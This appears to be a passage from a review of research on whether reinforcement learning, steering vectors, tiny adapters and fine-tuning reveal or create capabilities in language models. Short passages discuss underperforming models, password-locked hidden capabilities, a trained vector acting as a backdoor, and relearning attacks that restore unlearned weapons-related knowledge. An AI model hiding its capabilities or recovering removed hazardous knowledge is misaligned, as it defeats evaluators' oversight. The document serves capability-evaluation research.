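*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the originals overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

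Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The original model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

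Because guessing could explain the result, the researchers read the original model's solutions to problems it rarely got right. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had done so on five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But the programming models had already had training beyond pretraining before the reinforcement learning, and one had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Those comparisons therefore show only what reinforcement learning added to that earlier training.

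Supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed the original model at every k (the number of attempts allowed per problem) that Yue and colleagues tried. The demonstrations apparently supplied solutions that the original model would not have sampled.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Invisible Leash?* that the questions models could no longer solve after reinforcement learning outnumbered those they could newly solve, at the numbers of attempts tested. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models for longer and concluded that this expands what they can solve. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in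 Base LLMs* that the ProRL team reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) write in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL's gains came on artificial reasoning tasks that the original models did poorly on.

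### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues think pass@k gives original models too much credit. They count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. There were too many solutions for people to read, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model check each one several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as it usually does. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the original model's training data was collected. The two models differed little on two easier tests, because the original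 model needed few attempts to solve the problems with correct reasoning. On Minerva, the trained model was no better.

This seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' manual check of solutions, but they covered only a few AIME 2024 problems and looked for at least one valid solution. The automatic judge covered far more solutions and probably made more mistakes. It may also have marked down the original model for leaving out steps the model could have written.

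Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so it receives an above-average reward and training makes it more probable. Suppose valid reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%, and the model reasons validly in a tenth of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.27, so valid attempts score on average 0.63 above it and flawed ones 0.07 below. This is a good reason to expect better reasoning, but it assumes that the model already reasons validly some of the time, so it fits the view that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

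### Improvement without informative rewards

If a model improves after training with rewards that don't indicate which answers are right, the rewards cannot have taught it the answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate at mathematics after training with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the idea with three kinds of misleading reward: rewards assigned by coin toss, rewards for wrong answers with penalties for right ones, and rewards for agreeing with the model's own most common wrong answer.

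This is strong evidence that training revealed something, but it may not have been an ability to reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to test questions that had leaked into the model's earlier training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* traces them to shortcuts inside the model that recall memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that Qwen2.5-Math had presumably not seen, and finds that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens, because the algorithm limits the size of each update. A researcher who saw only the higher score could have mistaken it for new mathematical skill, which makes a run with random rewards a useful control, much like training a probe on random labels.

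Some researchers leave out training altogether. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) choose whole answers in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, which strongly favours the most probable answers. This differs from favouring more probable tokens at each step. Suppose a model starts with token A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. It starts with B 60% of the time and then picks one of six endings with equal probability. The complete answer beginning with A has a probability of 0.4, and each of the others has 0.1. Raising the first tokens' probabilities to the fourth power makes the model choose A only 16% of the time, while raising the complete answers' probabilities to the same power makes it choose A 98% of the time.

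Karan and Du report that this worked about as well as reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, when each method gave one answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a much faster version that matched or beat theirs in 13 of 16 comparisons. If a model can do as well without any change to its weights, reinforcement learning need not have given it a new ability.

Later results for the sampling method are less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models and a set of 500 competition problems, where it recovered 18% to 27% of the improvement that reinforcement learning produced. On AIME, which is harder, it did no better overall than always taking the most probable token. They limited all responses to 8,192 tokens, and many from the sampling method ended in repetition or never reached an answer, so a higher limit might have helped.

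### A few decisions in each solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also combined the two models. At each step, their program compared the original model's most probable token with the trained model's. If the two differed, it used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the original model. It used the trained model's token only about 4% of the time, but this recovered 90.5% of the improvement on the 2022 to 2025 AIME problems.

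The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the original model start with this word recovered 35% of the improvement. This trivial change to the prompt revealed an ability the original model already had. Copying other habits of the trained model did not work. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that made the original model write "Wait" lowered its accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

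The combined model kept its lead as the number of attempts grew:

| AIME 2022–2025, Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

These scores count only final answers, and random guessing would score about 23% at k = 256. The combined model's lead over the original model at k = 256 could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't.

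The 4% does not prove that reinforcement learning adds very little. A weak chess player who could ask a grandmaster about one move in 25 would play much better, and knowing the right move at those moments is a large part of a grandmaster's skill. The original model wrote most of each solution, so it must have had most of the skills involved, but the experiment does not show that it could have made the remaining choices itself. Using its own most probable token at the points of disagreement led to a much smaller improvement. A low pass@256 does not fully measure what the trained model can contribute, since its tokens helped solve problems that it often failed to solve by itself.

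### New combinations of old skills

Researchers can be sure what a model knew beforehand if they taught it everything themselves. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes how Yuan and colleagues did this in 2025. They first trained models on single functions, f and g, and withheld problems that combined them, as in f(g(x)). For example, g might double every letter in a word and f might reverse it, so that "ab" becomes "bbaa". Reinforcement learning then helped the models work out combinations they had not seen. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that reinforcement learning does more than raise the probability of answers a model could already give.

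*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports something similar for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to write programs. Its success rate jumped after about 200 steps of training. It could then combine skills it had learned separately, which it had almost never done before, but it still failed at problems that needed a new kind of solution.

The most informative of these experiments is by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who also controlled pretraining. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems with 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps,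 which the original model occasionally solved, also helped with problems of 15 to 20 steps, which it almost never solved.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the choice of tasks explains most of the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested models on ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining had covered well, so reinforcement learning had little left to add. The experiments that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining had hardly covered. Training can extend what a model can do only if the problems are hard enough that it has something to learn and easy enough that it sometimes succeeds.

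The models also needed to learn the basic skills in pretraining. Another experiment put the same kind of arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when examples from the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, all of them simple two-step problems, it succeeded even on 20-step problems.

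Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a stricter limit in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several calculations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards is easier on the first kind, and working backwards is easier on the second. They taught one model to work only forwards, one to work only backwards, and one to pick either method at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%, and neither developed the method it lacked. The model taught both methods learned which one suited which problem and reached at least 95%.

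So reinforcement learning can combine skills and make them work on longer problems, but in these experiments it did not add skills the models lacked. In some of the experiments it still gave the models a new capability by an ordinary standard, since they could hardly ever solve the longer problems before. The small models that learned to calculate with zero had also started with something useful, but not the full skill.

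### The free-energy account

Li and Liu offer a general way to describe these cases in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. In physics, free energy combines a system's energy with its disorder. In their version, an answer has low energy if it earns a high reward, and training tries to keep the average energy low without moving the model's probabilities too far from the original ones. The best compromise is

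q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the original probability of answer y to question x, q is its new probability and R is its reward. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If β is 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 13%. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 22,000 and the probability rises to 96%. A modest change in β can therefore make a model seem to have suddenly gained a new ability, even though it could already produce the answer. If the original probability was zero, it stays at zero whatever the reward.

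Almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu count a capability as conferred only if it was outside the original model's *accessible support*, meaning whatever the model can produce with limited sampling, search and training. The key evidence that training revealed a behaviour is that the original model can already produce it when given more attempts. Li and Liu also describe answers behind a barrier, which require a long series of individually improbable steps. They expect that rewards alone won't be enough to reach these answers, and that the model will also need something like search, tools or credit for correct intermediate steps.

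The experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue is a fair test of this criterion. Problems with 2 to 10 steps are a clear case of revealing, because the original model could solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Problems with 15 to 20 steps look like a case of conferring, but that classification can depend on how many attempts the original model is allowed. Suppose the original model gets each step right with probability 0.6. It then solves a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is about 0.5%. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model solves the problem in 36% of attempts. This training counts as conferring if the budget is 128 attempts, but as revealing if the budget is 100,000, because the original model would then solve the problem about 97% of the time.

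Li and Liu accept that what a model can achieve depends on how much computation it uses and how its answers are sampled. How much computation is sensible depends on the use. If a program can easily check answers, a user can generate 10,000 and keep one that works, so a rare success is nearly as good as a reliable one. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless when nobody can tell which answer is right, and making it reliable gives its users an ability they did not have.

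In the experiment, the models also got better at the longest problems after training on shorter ones, without search or tools. The account doesn't explain this, because its formula treats each question separately. The formula also explains less when developers drop the restraint on how far a model may move, as many do. Yue and colleagues dropped it, which amounts to setting β to zero. The formula would then put all the probability on right answers, however rare they were at first, yet their models' pass@256 fell during training. The drop must have come from which answers the models sampled and how they learned from them.

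### From small models to frontier systems

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and in 2025 Wen and colleagues noted that most studies had used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The controlled experiments used much smaller models. They can show that reinforcement learning sometimes extends what a model can do and often does not, but they can't show how much of a frontier system's ability came from it, because that depends on how much training the developer did, which problems were used, and what the model had already learned.

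A much longer training run could give a model more new ability than these experiments suggest. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend testing a model repeatedly during training and choosing problems that it fails at first but sometimes solves. As the model improves, problems that were once too hard become suitable. Many small extensions might then add up to an ability far beyond the original model's, even if each one built on something the model could already do. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually make a model surpass the original, and thought that better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might help.

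A larger model, though, has probably learned more in pretraining, so reinforcement learning has more to reveal. *Primitives and Paths* cites evidence that habits such as checking one's work and going back after a mistake affect how much a model gains. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same training, and models first trained on text full of them improved more. Two models with similar scores before reinforcement learning could therefore have very different scores after it.

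Outsiders usually cannot run the comparison on a frontier system because they lack access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Even developers would struggle to run it for tasks that take hours, since 256 attempts at each problem would be expensive. And a model that fails all 256 attempts may still learn the task by training on easier tasks. Evaluators should therefore not treat a base model's pass@256 as an upper limit on what it could do after reinforcement learning.

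## What does steering a model's activations show?

Researchers can also bring out a behaviour by adding numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Because this does not change the weights, many regard it as good evidence that the model already had any capability that appears.

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to that list. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers. A steering vector is another list of 4,096 numbers, which the researcher adds at a chosen layer:

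h′ = h + αv,

where h is the token's activations, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength.

### Making a steering vector

The simplest method compares a model's activations in two conditions. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed the Master Key Hypothesis, wanted a vector for step-by-step reasoning. They gave a model each mathematics question twice, once with a prompt that asked only for the answer and once with a prompt that ended "Let's think step by step". They recorded the activations at the last token each time, and in one version of the method they averaged the differences over n questions:

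v = (1/n) × Σ [h(step-by-step prompt, question i) − h(direct prompt, question i)].

Effects specific to one question tend to cancel out, leaving the effect that changing the prompt has every time. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, although the researchers did use a separate set of questions to choose the steering strength and other settings.

The other method is to train the vector like a set of weights while keeping the rest of the model frozen. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) put one vector at the end of each layer and trained these vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

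Their vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% after reinforcement learning on all the weights. They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning skills, but say this depends on a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains.

### Why unchanged weights prove little

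That assumption is hard to defend in general, because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a parameter. The last step in a layer typically multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W and adds a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias. If a researcher then adds v to every token, the result is

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v).

The researcher could save b + v as the new bias, delete the steering code and get the same outputs. (Some models have no biases, which is equivalent to having biases of zero.) So whether the weights count as changed depends only on where the researcher stores v.

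Fine-tuning can also be a form of steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied fine-tuned models that had drawn surprisingly broad conclusions from their training data. In many cases, the low-rank adapter had essentially learned to add one constant vector, which pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly had the same effect, even for a backdoor, a behaviour that is supposed to appear only after a particular trigger.

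A steering vector can also hold a lot of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues brought a large base model to 72% on GSM8K with a program of only 4,358 bits, so one vector could hold fifteen such programs. The vectors for a 32-layer model, one per layer, could hold about 2.1 million bits in total.

A trained vector may use very little of this room, but it can still contain information the model lacked. For example, somebody could train a vector until the model answered every question with one stranger's phone number. The model could already write digits, but the number would come from the vector.

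### Where the vector came from

It would be easy to tell that the vector had supplied the phone number, because the steered model would give the same reply to every prompt. A vector that helps a model solve thousands of new problems, each with a different answer, cannot simply contain the answers. But it could still contain a rule for solving them, so how the researcher obtained the vector also matters.

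If adding the mean difference in activations between two prompts makes a model show an ability, that is fairly good evidence that the model already had it. The model itself computed those changes when it processed the second prompt, so adding them is much like giving it that prompt. If the prompt doesn't supply the ability, the vector probably doesn't either. A vector trained on correct solutions is weaker evidence, because the solutions may contain a method that the model lacked.

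An improvement from random noise would be even stronger evidence that the model already had the capability. Suppose a tester suspects a model is underperforming, adds random numbers to its activations or weights, and sees its score clearly rise. The noise contains no information about the task, so it can't have supplied the skill. More likely, it disrupted whatever was holding the skill back. Choosing the best of 1,000 noise samples does add some information, but no more than about 10 bits.

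A tester could also search for steering vectors without using a task, for instance by looking for vectors that greatly change the activations in later layers, and then see what the steered model does. A skill found this way would be hard to attribute to the search, because the search didn't target any particular skill.

### A change of 26 bytes

A small enough change to a model's weights has no room for a skill, regardless of who trained it or on what data. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces an extreme version of a low-rank adapter. The method adjusts each grid of weights only along its two most important directions. It uses fixed random numbers to turn a few trained numbers into those adjustments, and many grids can share the same trained number.

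Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised accuracy only to 83%. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as the text "Let's think step by step". A method for solving word problems couldn't fit in that space, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

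Much of the gain in the first experiment may have come from adapting to the way the test was run. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model scores 88.2% under different test conditions, and training 13 numbers raises its score to 91.8%. Harder problems left more room for improvement. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

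Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored and that training changed only the style, perhaps by making the answers longer. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that they learned the skill in pretraining.

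The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained were much larger than 26 bytes, but most of what they brought out was also available from an ordinary prompt. One of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 0.6% of the GSM8K problems before training and 73.8% with steering. An answer counted only if the model put it in a special box, which a base model rarely does unprompted. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the same base model with a step-by-step prompt and a different answer format, and it solved 67.5%.

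In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) later examined what vectors trained this way do at particular layers. The last layer's vector mainly affected the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more probable. The vector at the layer before it favoured words that describe a process and symbols that structure an answer. These look more like ways of starting and organising a solution than like mathematical knowledge.

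### Steering base models to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models to try to reproduce what the reasoning models built from them had learned. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.

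The combined system then worked like this:

1. The base model writes the solution, and the reasoning model reads along.
2. If both would choose the same next token, the system uses it.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is needed, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.
4. The steered base model chooses the token.

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. For the four reasoning models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering recovered on average 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. It recovered about 11% for the other five, all of which had learned from demonstrations. The contrast is clear for three reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B:

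| GSM8K, by how the reasoning model was trained | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% |

The low scores in the last two rows make the result in the first row more convincing. All three vectors had the same capacity, so if training a vector could easily install a new way of reasoning, it should have worked in every case. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while demonstrations teach it new ones. They acknowledge that a better way of training the vectors might also have worked for the models that learned from demonstrations.

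Two of the pairs served as controls. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the base models perform worse than they did without steering. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

The system steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions contain too little information to produce right answers by themselves. But each choice among 15 vectors can supply about 3.9 bits. Steering 40 tokens in a 400-token solution could therefore supply up to about 156 bits, which is more than enough to specify a whole number below 1,000, since that takes only 10.

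The system is unlikely to have given the base model answers this way, but it did help the model at important moments. When the researchers steered at random positions, the recovery fell to 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model and below zero for a smaller one. The results show that the base models could carry out the steps, but not that they could have chosen when to take them. If the capability is solving problems reliably without help, reinforcement learning may have conferred it by combining steps the model could already carry out.

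### A capability that appears before prompts can reach it

Researchers can check whether a vector supplies a capability by trying the same intervention on earlier versions of the model. If the vector alone supplies the capability, the intervention should succeed at any stage of training. Park, Okawa and colleagues did this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

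With ordinary prompts, some models succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When Park and colleagues strengthened the signal for "blue" inside the model, all five training runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked from about the same point. Neither method worked much earlier, so the model must have learned something by then that the interventions did not provide. The researchers suggest that it had learned to vary size and colour separately, and that further training mostly taught it to connect prompts to this ability.

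They found something similar with photographs of faces. A model trained without any pictures of women in hats never produced them from ordinary prompts, even after 2 million training steps, but it did when steered. These are simple combinations of features that the models had seen separately, and image generators differ from language models. Still, the same check would work for a language model whose developer had saved copies of it during training.

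### Moving a direction from one model to another

A vector made from one model's activations can also steer a different model. This seems more like conferring a capability, since the vector comes from outside the steered model. The two models' activations may be lists of different lengths, so Balasubramanian and colleagues run the same questions through both models and calculate a linear rule that approximately converts one model's activations into the other's. They use this rule to convert the steering vector.

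They first moved the direction for step-by-step reasoning between models of different sizes. The table gives scores on GSM8K:

| Steered model | Source of the direction | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt | Source model, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% | 77.3% |
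| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% | 66.6% |

The third row is the best evidence that a direction taken from another model can reveal a capability. The smaller Gemma model solved only 13.3% of the problems even with the step-by-step prompt, yet its direction helped the larger one solve 60.1%. The smaller model could not have supplied a skill it barely had. The larger model also did well when simply asked to reason in steps, which is independent evidence that it already had the skill. A direction from the larger, much better model hardly helped the smaller one.

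The results for a second kind of direction are harder to interpret. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed it by subtracting a base model's activations from those of its post-trained version, with the same step-by-step prompt for both. Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a direction from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained version of the larger model scored 67.8%.

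In this case, a step-by-step prompt had not been enough, and the small post-trained model scored 75.6%, higher than the steered one, so the direction could have contributed something new. Steering was also less dependable here. When the researchers calculated a direction from a different set of problems and moved it from the 14-billion-parameter model to the smaller base model, the score fell from 52.3% to 49.5%.

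Balasubramanian and colleagues say that their method can expose a dormant capability but cannot add one the model lacks. But they define a capability as latent if steering can bring it out, so any successful steering would count as revealing. Their claim can be tested only if there is another way to tell that the capability was already there, such as finding a prompt that elicits it or sampling many attempts.

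### What a failure to steer shows

Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation methods on models with hidden capabilities. Steering failed to get the models to answer multiple-choice questions that they could answer with the right prompts. The models had the capability, so failing to elicit a capability by steering is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

Computing a steering vector as a difference in mean activations requires two conditions, one in which the model shows the capability and one in which it doesn't. Someone who knows a locked model's password can compare its activations with and without the password. An evaluator who doesn't know the password has to guess which conditions to compare, and may end up with a vector for something else.

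A fixed vector also adds the same values to every token's activations, while some skills may need adjustments that depend on the input. A math version of Qwen2.5 scored 79.9% on GSM8K with vectors trained by Sinii and colleagues. With a low-rank adapter, whose effect varies with the input, it scored 85.4%, close to the 86.5% from training every weight.

Even a good direction can fail with the wrong settings. Balasubramanian and colleagues found no combination of settings that worked best for every model and test. In some failed attempts, the conversion between models was too detailed, and the steered model reasoned in Chinese about questions in English.

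When a prompt and a steering vector both fail, the second failure may also add little evidence. The small Gemma model did badly with both, but the vector was derived from the same step-by-step prompt's effect on a larger model. If the small model couldn't use the prompt, a vector that imitates the prompt's effect was unlikely to help. A post-trained version of this model solved 60.3% of the problems. The two failures alone can't show whether post-training taught it to solve them or revealed a skill that neither method could reach.

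## Can fine-tuning bring back what was removed or never learned?

Two models can fail the same test for different reasons. One learned the material in pretraining, but its developer then trained it to forget, which researchers call *unlearning*. The other never learned it, because its developer filtered it out of the pretraining data. If revealing a capability differs from conferring one, the same fine-tuning should affect these models differently. The unlearned model should recover quickly, perhaps even when the fine-tuning data leaves out the material, much as two weeks in Lyon would bring back Ben's French. The filtered model should have to learn everything from the fine-tuning data, like Clara.

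### Training on some facts and testing on others

If somebody retrains an unlearned model on the facts it has forgotten, it will get them right again whether or not it still stored them, because the training data contains the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by holding some of the facts back:

1. They collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
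2. They train the model to forget all of them.
3. They retrain it on four fifths of them.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth.

As in the Gene Ontology experiment, correct answers about the held-out facts are evidence that the model had already stored them.

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact completely. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If θ is the model's weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the true answer, removal requires

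I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing tells us about another. In other words, if the organisation had begun in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, its weights after unlearning should look no different. Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as evidence.

They tested Llama 3 8B on three sets of 785 facts each from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, and questions from WMDP, a quiz on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. One unlearning method made the model's text about the facts less probable, another (RMU) scrambled its activations when it read about them, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They then retrained the model on each set's facts, holding out 157 at a time to test it. The recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy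 after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, was at least 88% for every method and every set, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so the recovery rate includes some lucky guesses. If the original model got 80% right, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model got about 70% after retraining. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 83% of the original model's advantage over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model got only 25% of other questions right, retraining brought back most of the held-out years.

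These methods seem to give the model a general tendency to get such questions wrong, and retraining on some of the facts removes this tendency for all of them. The tendency closely resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models. Deeb and Roger checked that their test can detect information hidden this way by building a model known to still have it. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

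Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. When Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays in the ordinary way and then made it forget them, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model must have got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right after retraining. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise reports that models handling both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. A fact conferred by fine-tuning may therefore be stored less securely than one from pretraining, even if the model uses both in the same way.

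### Did the retraining teach the answers?

The design works only if the held-out facts are independent of the facts used for fine-tuning, which is hard to guarantee. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented. A tester who believed the model had once known about them would have concluded that fine-tuning had recovered lost knowledge.

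The model presumably learned something about how the questions were written. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Three large models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options.

This makes some results harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues cite a model that originally scored 64.4% on the biology questions, 29.9% after unlearning, and 62.4% after retraining on just five examples from outside the forgotten material. Five examples could hardly have taught it hundreds of facts, so the retraining must have revealed something, but part of that could have been skill at guessing. Guessing alone is less likely to have brought the model within two points of its original score.

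The best safeguard is again a control, a model that never learned the facts but gets the same retraining. Deeb and Roger used one for the birthdays but could not for the pretrained facts, because no copy of Llama 3 existed without them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison in much simpler systems that store facts as links between items. Retraining also improved the system that had never learned the facts, so a tester who compared the unlearned system only with its own earlier score would have overestimated how much it had kept.

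### Newer unlearning methods

Some later methods withstand this kind of test better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model trained to forget well-known facts on five topics and then retrained on two of them. The model correctly answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split and reports that an addition to existing methods reduces how much a model recovers.

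But low recovery does not prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could be hidden in a different part of the model's weights, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Each topic could also be hidden separately, which might explain some of the result with five topics.

The retraining data may also have the wrong form. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), questions about other people and things restored forgotten facts when they had the same sentence structure as the forgotten questions. Text about the same people as the forgotten questions, but in a different format, did not. For example, if a model has forgotten where a certain author was born, training it on questions about where other authors were born may bring the fact back, while training it on an essay about the author's novels may not. Feng and colleagues also found that models tended to need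 fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who tries only one format could therefore mistake hidden facts for missing ones, as could have happened with GPT-3.5's chess.

### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about certain dangerous areas of biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

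O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew about the removed subject using WMDP questions, leaving out those that large models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

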